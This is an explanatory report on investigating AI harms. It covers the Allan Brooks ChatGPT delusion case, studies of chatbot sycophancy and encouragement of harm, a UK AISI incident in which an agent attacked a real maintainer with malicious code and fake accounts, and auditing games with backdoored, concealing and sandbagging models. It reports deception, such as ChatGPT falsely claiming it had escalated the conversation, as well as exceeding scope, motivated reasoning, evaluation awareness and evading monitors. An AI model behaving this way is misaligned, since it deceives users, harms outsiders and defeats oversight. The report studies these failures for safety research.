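Adler studied the whole transcript of more than a million words and published an analysis in October 2025. He also applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and published in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025). Each classifier is a prompt for a language model to judge whether a message shows a certain behaviour, so anyone with a transcript can use it.

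| Behaviour | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Excessive validation of the user | Over 80% |
| Unwavering agreement | Over 85% |
| Affirming that the user is unique | Over 90% |

The first figure comes from Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) and the other two from Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler concluded that if anyone at OpenAI had been using these tools, "the concerning signs were there". He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI's reply to Nolan listed improvements for users in distress but did not mention the classifiers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company was running them on live conversations.

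Adler already knew the outcome, so his analysis is open to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was. The classifiers reduce this problem because OpenAI had published them before Brooks's conversation began and they score each message without using anything that came later. But an analyst still decides which classifiers to report and how high a score should cause alarm.

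The percentages also need a baseline from ordinary long conversations. If the same classifiers flag 20% of replies there, 85% is far above normal. But if they flag 70%, because ChatGPT agreed with nearly everyone in May 2025, OpenAI could not have picked Brooks out without flagging a huge number of other users. The fault would then be in the model's general behaviour, which a static audit could have found with less work.

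An average over three weeks also does not show when the flattery became severe. A warning on the second day could have spared Brooks most of the ordeal, but by the twentieth it would have been nearly useless. To test Adler's conclusion more fairly, researchers could give reviewers the first hundred messages of this conversation, mixed in with the openings of ordinary conversations, and ask which users were in trouble.

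### A false promise to report the conversation

Once Brooks realised that he had been misled, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later claimed that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted from the session and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

ChatGPT had no way to request a human review, but its claims to have done so were so convincing that Adler, who knew how the systems worked, asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability. The company confirmed that it had not. Landymore notes that ChatGPT also cannot see whether automatic flags exist. Some may have existed in Brooks's case, but ChatGPT's statements are not evidence that they did. An investigator should treat anything a chatbot writes about its own internal workings as output to examine, and look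 for the facts in the operator's logs.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI support, describing the psychological harm and enclosing excerpts. According to Adler, the replies were mostly generic and included advice on personalisation settings, and nobody passed the case to the company's safety team. User complaints had led Anthropic to its server faults that summer, but those complaints were numerous and engineers were looking for a cause. Detecting a delusion from a single complaint depends on a support worker recognising what it describes.

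### The records an investigation needs

The transcript shows what Brooks and ChatGPT wrote, but explaining why ChatGPT wrote its replies requires several other records, most of which only OpenAI holds.

| Record | What it would settle | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | What each side wrote, in what order, across all chats | The user and OpenAI, unless the user has deleted some |
| Times | When the behaviour changed, how long the user went without a break, which updates were live | OpenAI; the user's copy may include them |
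| Exact model version | Whether a particular release caused the behaviour | OpenAI; users usually see only a product name |
| System prompt | Whether hidden instructions encouraged the tone | OpenAI |
| Memory | What the model received from earlier chats before each reply | OpenAI; users may see saved notes, but not which ones shaped a reply |
| Safety flags | What OpenAI's software detected, and whether anyone saw it | OpenAI |

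Detailed timestamps matter in this case because 300 hours over 21 days is more than 14 hours a day. They would show whether Brooks was typing for most of that time or had left the chat open.

The model version matters because OpenAI had finished withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update about a week before 6 May. OpenAI told Nolan only that Brooks had used "an earlier version of ChatGPT". If Brooks used the restored version of GPT-4o, that version was still sycophantic enough to sustain a three-week delusion. That would support Zvi Mowshowitz's claim that ChatGPT was already reinforcing delusions before the April update. If OpenAI had changed the model again in early May, the explanation might be different.

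Adler was able to partly reconstruct one of the missing records by running the published classifiers. As with the scores in the Raine lawsuit, the result can't replace OpenAI's original flags. OpenAI may have to disclose those flags in Brooks's lawsuit, since courts can order a company to hand over relevant records. A researcher without a lawsuit has to rely on what OpenAI decides to publish. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler warned that companies tend to share information that reflects well on them.

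### Nineteen users who reported harm

An investigator with only one transcript cannot tell what is typical of such conversations from what is peculiar to Brooks. A Stanford-led team therefore studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*). Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. Brooks helped the team find participants. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

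The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. The team counted a score of 7 as a match for most codes but required 9 for codes about harm.

To check the labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves. The model agreed with their majority view 78% of the time, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.57. The researchers agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61 on a similar measure. Agreement was much lower for some codes. The model's kappa was 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, as ChatGPT did when it promised Brooks a review.

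Two researchers also read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels and 82 of the 133 violent ones. Their review removed false alarms but could not recover messages the model had missed, such as those that used euphemisms.

Several patterns appear across the logs.

- At least 70% of the chatbots' messages contained something the team counted as sycophancy. In 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.
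- In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.
- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.
- After a suicidal message, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.
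- After a violent message, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, probably by confusing the two figures.

The sycophancy figure is less alarming than it looks, because one of the codes it includes covers summarising what the user has said. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, and good therapists do it too. The figures on violence are more troubling, although they come from only 82 messages.

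Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message. These messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply attached may have talked longer and written more of them. Moore and colleagues present the link as a correlation and call for studies that could establish a cause.

### Who is missing from the sample

The sample leaves out anyone who was harmed but does not know it. Someone who still believes that a chatbot is conscious has no reason to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The sample also leaves out people too ashamed to share their logs and most of those who died, unless their families came forward. The team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the finding that every participant had delusional thoughts follows from how the team chose them.

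The study has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it shows how common a behaviour is among harmed users but not how dangerous it is. Even if chatbots claimed sentience to nearly every user who came to harm, most users who saw such a claim might be fine if such harm is rare. Most alarms about suicide are false for the same reason. A company would still have good reason to stop the claims, since they are false and do users little good, but it could not use them alone to identify people in danger.

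No one can calculate a rate of harm from these cases either. Nolan cites researchers who had counted at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals by October 2025. That month, Axios reports, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The 17 cases are only those that reached the press, while the 560,000 people include some who were ill before they used ChatGPT. The number of people whom ChatGPT made ill probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two figures.

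### RealHarm: turning incidents into tests

Investigators can reuse a documented failure as a test, but most incident reports contain too little detail for this. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) records the Brooks case in a two-sentence, AI-generated summary. That is enough to count the case, but a tester would need the conversation itself.

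*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much is lost at this stage. The team, from the AI testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites. They kept only those with credible evidence and a public record of all or a large part of the exact conversation, which left 68 conversations.

The researchers made a safe counterpart for each one. They kept the user's messages, had GPT-4o draft new replies for the chatbot, and then edited the drafts. A good moderation system should flag the original but not the rewritten version, so testing on the pairs measures both errors. The team tested ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models instructed to act as moderators. The table includes seven of the ten moderation systems.

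| System | Unsafe conversations flagged, of 68 | Safe versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LangchainEval | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, as moderator | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |
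| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as moderator | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o, as moderator | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The paper's "false positive rate" is actually the share of a system's flags that were wrong, so the percentages here are instead the number of false alarms divided by 68.

OpenAI's moderation software missed 60 of the 68 failures, though it was not necessarily malfunctioning. More than a third of the incidents the team reviewed involved misinformation, and a filter built to find hate or self-harm cannot detect that a chatbot has invented a fact. A company that relies on such a filter as its only safeguard would miss most of these failures.

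The comparison favours the general-purpose models in some respects. They received RealHarm's list of hazards, which the researchers derived from these same incidents, and their training data may have included famous cases. They also received whole conversations, which most of the other systems could not process.

The scoring also helped some of the simpler filters. For systems that judge one message at a time, the researchers counted a flag on the user's message as a detection in the unsafe set, but checked only the chatbot's messages in the safe set. A filter that flagged a provocative question could therefore gain a detection without risking a false alarm on the same question.

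RealHarm has only 68 pairs of conversations, so a difference of one or two conversations between systems is not meaningful. By the rule of three, a system that raises no false alarms on this set could still wrongly flag up to about 4% of similar safe conversations. At ChatGPT's scale, that would be too many for any team to review. Le Jeune and colleagues, who built RealHarm, warn against treating it as a quantitative benchmark.

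RealHarm also covers only failures that could hurt the company running the chatbot. Damage to reputation was the main harm in 87% of incidents. A company can use the collection to learn which failures get into the news, but a user who quietly loses touch with reality may never embarrass the company. Brooks's case became public because he recovered, kept his logs and spoke to a reporter.

### Testing newer models on real histories

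RealHarm tested systems from early 2025 or before, and newer work tests the chatbots themselves. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned logs from 18 users who had experienced delusional spirals into 589 conversation histories of up to 20 messages. The model under test replies to each user message based on the original conversation up to that point, so its own replies never accumulate. GPT-5.1 then checks the replies for 16 behaviours taken from the earlier study's codes.

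| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original logs | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or close personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, but newer or larger models were not always better. Among Anthropic's models, the attachment figure rose from 13.6% for the small Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% for the larger Opus 4.7. A model can also do well on one behaviour and badly on another. The small model Qwen3.5-9B produced little delusional content but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

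The second column shows why missing records matter. GPT-4o produced most of the original replies, but its rates fell by roughly two-fifths or more when the researchers reran it on the same histories. The researchers suggest that the original product may have used a different system prompt, stored memories or another version of the model. If so, the benchmark understates the danger to real users.

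The selection of conversations could produce the same drop. Moore and colleagues chose histories because the bad behaviour had occurred in them. If a model gives a bad reply half the time and a researcher keeps only the conversations where it did, a rerun will look much better even if the model has not changed. Rerunning the original version many times with its original settings would separate the two explanations, but this requires the records that OpenAI holds.

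Longer histories made some results worse. When the researchers placed 350 earlier messages before a history, models failed to discourage self-harm after a suicidal message 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. This is some of the best evidence that short tests underestimate the risk in conversations like Brooks's. But every model was continuing a spiral that another chatbot had helped create, and might never have reached that point itself. The benchmark measures how a model responds to a delusion already under way, so a model that performs well could still start one.

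The scores also depend on the judge. The team's figures for agreement with humans are the same as those in the earlier study, where Gemini did the labelling, so they may not apply to GPT-5.1.

### What the work costs

Nobody has published a budget for these investigations, but the volume of text gives some idea of the work involved. At 250 words a minute, reading a million words once, without analysing them, takes about 67 hours. Reading the 391,562 messages in the Stanford-led study at ten seconds each would take nearly 1,100 hours, or about 27 working weeks. The team therefore used a model, though people still had to develop the codes over three rounds of checking. For DelusionEval, eight researchers reviewed the histories by hand.

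Reading the logs can be hardest for the person who wrote them. Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026 over a religious delusion that he says nearly killed him, needed six months before he could face reading his, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). An investigation that depends on victims for evidence will often start late, and by then the company may have retired the model or deleted its records.

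Privacy limits what investigators can share. Brooks let Adler read his transcript, but long personal conversations also contain details about relatives, colleagues and friends who have not consented. For DelusionEval, software replaced names and other identifiers, and then the researchers searched for any it had missed. The replacement names sometimes included professional titles that looked odd in a casual chat, which could help a model recognise that it was being tested.

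The *DelusionEval* paper contradicts itself on data access. It says in one place that the evaluation data are available online under a data use agreement, and in another that the team is releasing only the code. Either way, the team is withholding the extended histories because it could not reliably remove identifying details from so much text. Other researchers therefore cannot check the longer-context results on the same data, although those results are the most relevant to a conversation that lasted three weeks.

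## Replaying an incident under changed conditions: the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 inquiry

GPT-4o behaved better in reruns of delusional conversations than in the original logs, but the researchers could not say why because they lacked the original model version and settings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had both when it investigated an incident from its own testing in July 2026.

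The incident involved an agent, a language model that works through a long task by running commands and reading the results. As a security exercise, AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 turned instead to a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

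AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July. They then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

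AISI contributed to the incident by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the usual safeguards. Some of the task instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended route, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

In August, AISI was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action" (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). AISI and Anthropic both used replays to investigate this and published their findings on 23 October.

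The method also works for chatbots, because an agent's task and a conversation are both records that the model extends piece by piece. An investigator can cut either record off at a chosen point, change something in it and let the model continue. The investigator then has to simulate the results of the agent's commands or the chatbot user's later messages.

### How AISI rebuilt the scene

A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, from which the model continues. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the record up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, summarised it in this way and edited the summary. In the replays, another model made up a plausible result for each command, so nothing reached the real internet.

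The original summary had called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones in every replay. They then added as many as 16 clarifications. Some removed details that Mythos 5 had taken as signs of a simulation. In others, the researchers stated that the internet was live, that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the attack was out of scope.

For each model, the team ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. That made 225 replays per model and 2,250 across ten models. Each replay was limited to 50 turns. A replay counted as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful step against the maintainer.

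The clarifications did not lower the rate at which Mythos 5 continued the attack. With all 16 in place, it continued in 25 of 25 replays, which puts the true rate above about 89% with 95% confidence. The team also paused the replay at the same point and asked Mythos 5 about the situation. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, even though the same information did not stop it from continuing the attack in the replays.

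An explicit order had much more effect. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues still find those three concerning, although they point out that such an order would normally come from the user or the system prompt, not a summary. The summary still contained the model's own list of next steps, including the attack. Replays without that list would show how much of the persistence came from following an existing plan.

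### What a replay can establish about cause

In the original transcript, Mythos 5 refers to its target as part of the simulation. This mistaken belief may have caused the attack, or the model may have been making excuses for what it was already doing. If the belief was driving the attack, correcting it should have made the attack less frequent. It did not, so a lack of information about the maintainer is a poor explanation for why the attack continued.

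Other results also suggest that the models were making excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In about 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although the year was 2026. It also called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. Yet when another model reviewed the new evidence in 25 of these runs, it judged that the evidence pointed away from any link with the exercise in 18 runs and towards a link in only one run. AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training had rewarded finishing tasks, but it lacks the training information to test this.

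A replay measures the effect of a change from one point in one record. If the change lowers the failure rate, the investigator has found something that would have helped, but other changes might have helped as much. A replay can also miss a weak influence when it starts from a point where failure is nearly certain, as AISI's did.

None of the 16 clarifications corrected the faulty task instructions, so AISI's replays do not show whether Mythos 5 would have left the maintainer alone if the exercise had been solvable as intended. That question bears most on AISI's own responsibility.

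### Comparing two failure rates

To judge whether a change mattered, an investigator compares failure rates, and small numbers of replays make the comparison imprecise. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 12 of 40 replays, and in 4 of 40 after the investigator removes one sentence from the system prompt. The rates are *p*₁ = 30% and *p*₂ = 10%, so the fall is 20 percentage points. With *n* replays in each group, an approximate 95% interval for the true fall is

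(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}.

The square root is 0.087, so the margin is 17 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 37. The sentence probably contributed to the failures, but its effect could be trivial or account for all of them. If one more of the changed replays had failed, the interval would have reached zero.

| Replays in each group | Failures before and after | 95% interval for the fall |
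|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 and 4 | 3 to 37 points |
| 160 | 48 and 16 | 12 to 28 points |
| 400 | 120 and 40 | 15 to 25 points |

Quadrupling the number of replays halves the margin of error. Investigators also need to count how many changes they tried. If they test 16 unrelated changes one at a time and none has any effect, there is about a 56% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. A change picked out this way needs a fresh set of replays to confirm its effect.

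AISI's largest effect does not have this problem. The fall from 25 in 25 to 3 in 25 is 88 points, and even with so few replays the interval is roughly 66 to 96 points. (The formula above fails when a rate is 100%, so this figure comes from a method designed for small samples.)

### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic replayed the same run from several points. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, and that the rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Bot Mutiny does not give the number of replays, but chance would be unlikely to explain a 70-point fall even with ten replays in each group.

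This seems to contradict AISI's finding that information about the target made no difference, but AISI's replays began when the attack was already under way. When Anthropic also started from the middle or late stages, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% after edits showing that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum".

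The two sets of results are therefore consistent. A thought about harm seems to prevent the attack if it comes early enough, while facts added later change very little. The kind of edit may also matter, since Anthropic's early edit changed the model's own reasoning and AISI's edits changed a summary. Inserting AISI's clarifications at an early point would help separate the effect of timing from that of wording.

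For chatbots, this suggests replaying a harmful conversation from several points. An investigator who replays it only from the last harmful reply could conclude that nothing would have helped, even though a warning fifty messages earlier might have.

### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

AISI also wrote 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the behaviour was specific to one run. Each begins with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The test measures how far the model then goes in acting against outsiders.

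| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
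| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate fell in later Anthropic models and rose in later OpenAI models. GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when the attack looked impractical, and it might go further if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, since the model ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

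Some models look worse in the replays of the original incident than in the 100 scenarios. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the scenarios, but in the replays both frequently continued the attack that Mythos 5 had started, even where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 neither started an attack nor continued one. The replays also counted preparation, which explains part of the difference between the two tests. But a model may also be more willing to continue an attack than to start one, so an auditor should test both.

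AISI ran the new test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) appeared two months after the incident, which is fast for turning a failure into a test that can be run on other models.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer Anthropic models did much better. In Anthropic's replays, the newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI does not rule this out, but it points to evaluation awareness, because the newer models more often mentioned that they might be taking an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs.

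Awareness alone could explain the whole improvement only if it were nearly universal. If Mythos 5.1 behaved well whenever it recognised a test and otherwise attacked in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to bring its overall rate down to 0.3%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's measurements from inside the models, which suggest that awareness shaped Mythos 5.1's choices in 35% of the company's own audit transcripts. AISI's tests were different and may have been easier to recognise, but the gap is wide enough that training probably explains some of the improvement. This argument will weaken if awareness keeps rising, and the same measure reached 43% for Mythos 5.2.

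Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that the results of its commands were fabricated, and a model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely. AISI therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay analysis. But AISI recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 described its real target as simulated during the incident.

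The same habit could mislead production monitoring. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a different incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. It also said that the safeguards on its general-release model Fable 5, which are separate from that monitor, would have flagged the AISI incident immediately if they had been on.

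Both parties had an interest in the outcome of their inquiries, since AISI had set up the faulty exercise and Anthropic had trained the model. They also shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate investigations would be. AISI is giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access for an independent review.

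### Limits and costs

A rebuilt setting can differ from the original in ways that nobody notices. AISI's replays used edited summaries and invented command results. Both organisations also compared newer models by having them continue a record that Mythos 5 had written, a weakness that *DelusionEval* shares.

In the months after the incident, AISI could still run Mythos 5 and see its full reasoning. If OpenAI no longer has the version of GPT-4o that Allan Brooks used, no replay can establish what caused its replies, and testing a newer version can show only whether the problem persists.

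Järviniemi and colleagues give no budget. Their 100-scenario test took 3,300 runs, including extra ones for studying the models' reasoning. If each run cost $10 to $100, the total would be $33,000 to $330,000. Staff time and lost testing probably cost more. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August and could resume most testing only around the start of October, after several teams had worked on security. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar cases. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 11,000 hours to read them all.

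## Measuring auditors on models with planted faults

Somebody noticed every failure described so far, but calculating a detection rate also requires the number of faults that went unnoticed. An audit that finds eight faults in a chatbot has a detection rate of 80% if the chatbot has ten faults and 10% if it has eighty, and the audit report would look the same in both cases.

A second audit helps a little in estimating how many faults the first one missed. Suppose another auditor, working independently, finds ten faults in the same chatbot, including four of the eight that the first auditor found. This suggests that the first auditor's detection rate is 40% and that the chatbot has about 20 faults in all. But if both auditors overlook the same kinds of fault, as OpenAI's checks did in April 2025, this estimate of the detection rate will be too high.

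Researchers avoid the problem by training a known fault into a model and asking auditors who have not been told about it to find it.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model with a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training. It was first trained on invented documents about some 50 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models favour answers with odd features, such as chocolate in recipes or needless decimal places. Further training taught the model to exploit the flaws and conceal that it was doing so.

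*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the result concerns a single fault. The same people could not repeat the test because they now knew the answer.

Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play the game instead, since an agent can start afresh every time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings. If agents succeeded or failed independently, at least one in a group of only four would solve the game about 43% of the time, so the agents probably shared some errors, or the pooling lost some correct answers. Anthropic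 had also developed the agents on this game, which may have raised both figures.

Access made a large difference. Anthropic found that the agents could win only with tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data. Two unusual ways of prompting that had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model revealed almost nothing in the replication, which used a different model. An outsider with an ordinary account would probably have missed the replica's objective. The replication team did find an internal signal that appeared when the model exploited the flaws, but the team did not run the auditing game, so it could not tell whether auditors would have understood it.

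### Fifty-six models with known faults

AuditBench, released in February 2026, extends the approach to 14 behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, a model may invent citations about AI safety, favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

Each behaviour is in four models, which makes 56. The researchers planted it either by training a model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or by training it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which it had behaved that way. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at that stage, the models trained on documents admitted the behaviour in about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in about 9%. A further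 round of training taught the models not to admit it. The weaker version used examples of good concealment, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. The stronger version reduced both rates to about 2% or less.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under test in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if another model judged that any of the guesses described the planted behaviour.

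| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| One of three unusual ways of prompting, which the agent operated itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing up to 100 varied prompts at a time | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, the tool used in the audit with simulated patients | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

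Four other tools read or altered the model's internals. They helped on some models, but none of them matched the best prompting tools overall.

The target's training affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but 22.2% of the time on those trained on conversations with the stronger. In that hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool overall reached 86.6% on the easiest group. A company selling that tool could truthfully advertise this figure, but a buyer would learn very little from it about harder cases.

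The success rates also don't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted fault, and an agent that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones scores the same as an agent that gives ten good descriptions of the fault. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate the nine wrong guesses.

Sheshadri and colleagues do not report how much the experiment cost. With 16 runs for each model and set-up, it took 11,648 runs, in which the agent wrote about 290 million tokens. At an assumed $5 per million, those tokens would cost about $1,500, but processing the tools' output and running the target models would probably have cost several times more. The team found full runs too expensive for testing every design choice, so it used cheaper checks on 12 of the models instead.

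### Why good evidence may not lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check gave the agent little help, and the transcripts suggest three reasons.

One prompting tool has the model continue plain text instead of answering a user. In two-thirds of the runs that offered this tool, the agent never used it. Yet the same technique became the best tool in the study when a helper model wrote the prompts.

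Tools can also distract the auditing agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. Petri did help agents find the habit of deferring to mistaken users, which they found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

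Finally, agents misread evidence they had. One model's planted behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the format of programming tests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Working out an unknown fault from evidence is much harder than recognising evidence of a known one.

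Some of these results may reflect how well the researchers built each tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a redesigned honesty-steering tool found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool and 42% to 44% for an agent without steering. AuditBench's ranking is therefore weak evidence that access to a model's internals helps little. However, the redesigned tool's results cover only the models that were easier to audit.

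### False alarms in blind tests

To measure false alarms, researchers have to include models without the fault. Two blind games did so, with very different results.

| | Sandbagging game | Sabotage game |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | Two that deliberately did worse on some tests | Three that openly sabotaged Anthropic's work |
| Sound models | Three, with odd habits meant to mislead | Two |
| Auditors | A team of three or four people | One person with an automated agent |
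| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 2 hours |
| Faulty models caught | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sound models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The sandbagging game comes from Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The auditors relied heavily on transcripts and prompting, and the decoys' quirks made sound models look like sandbaggers. In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, which exposed the one they had missed. But it sometimes improved sound models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, about what random guessing would achieve.

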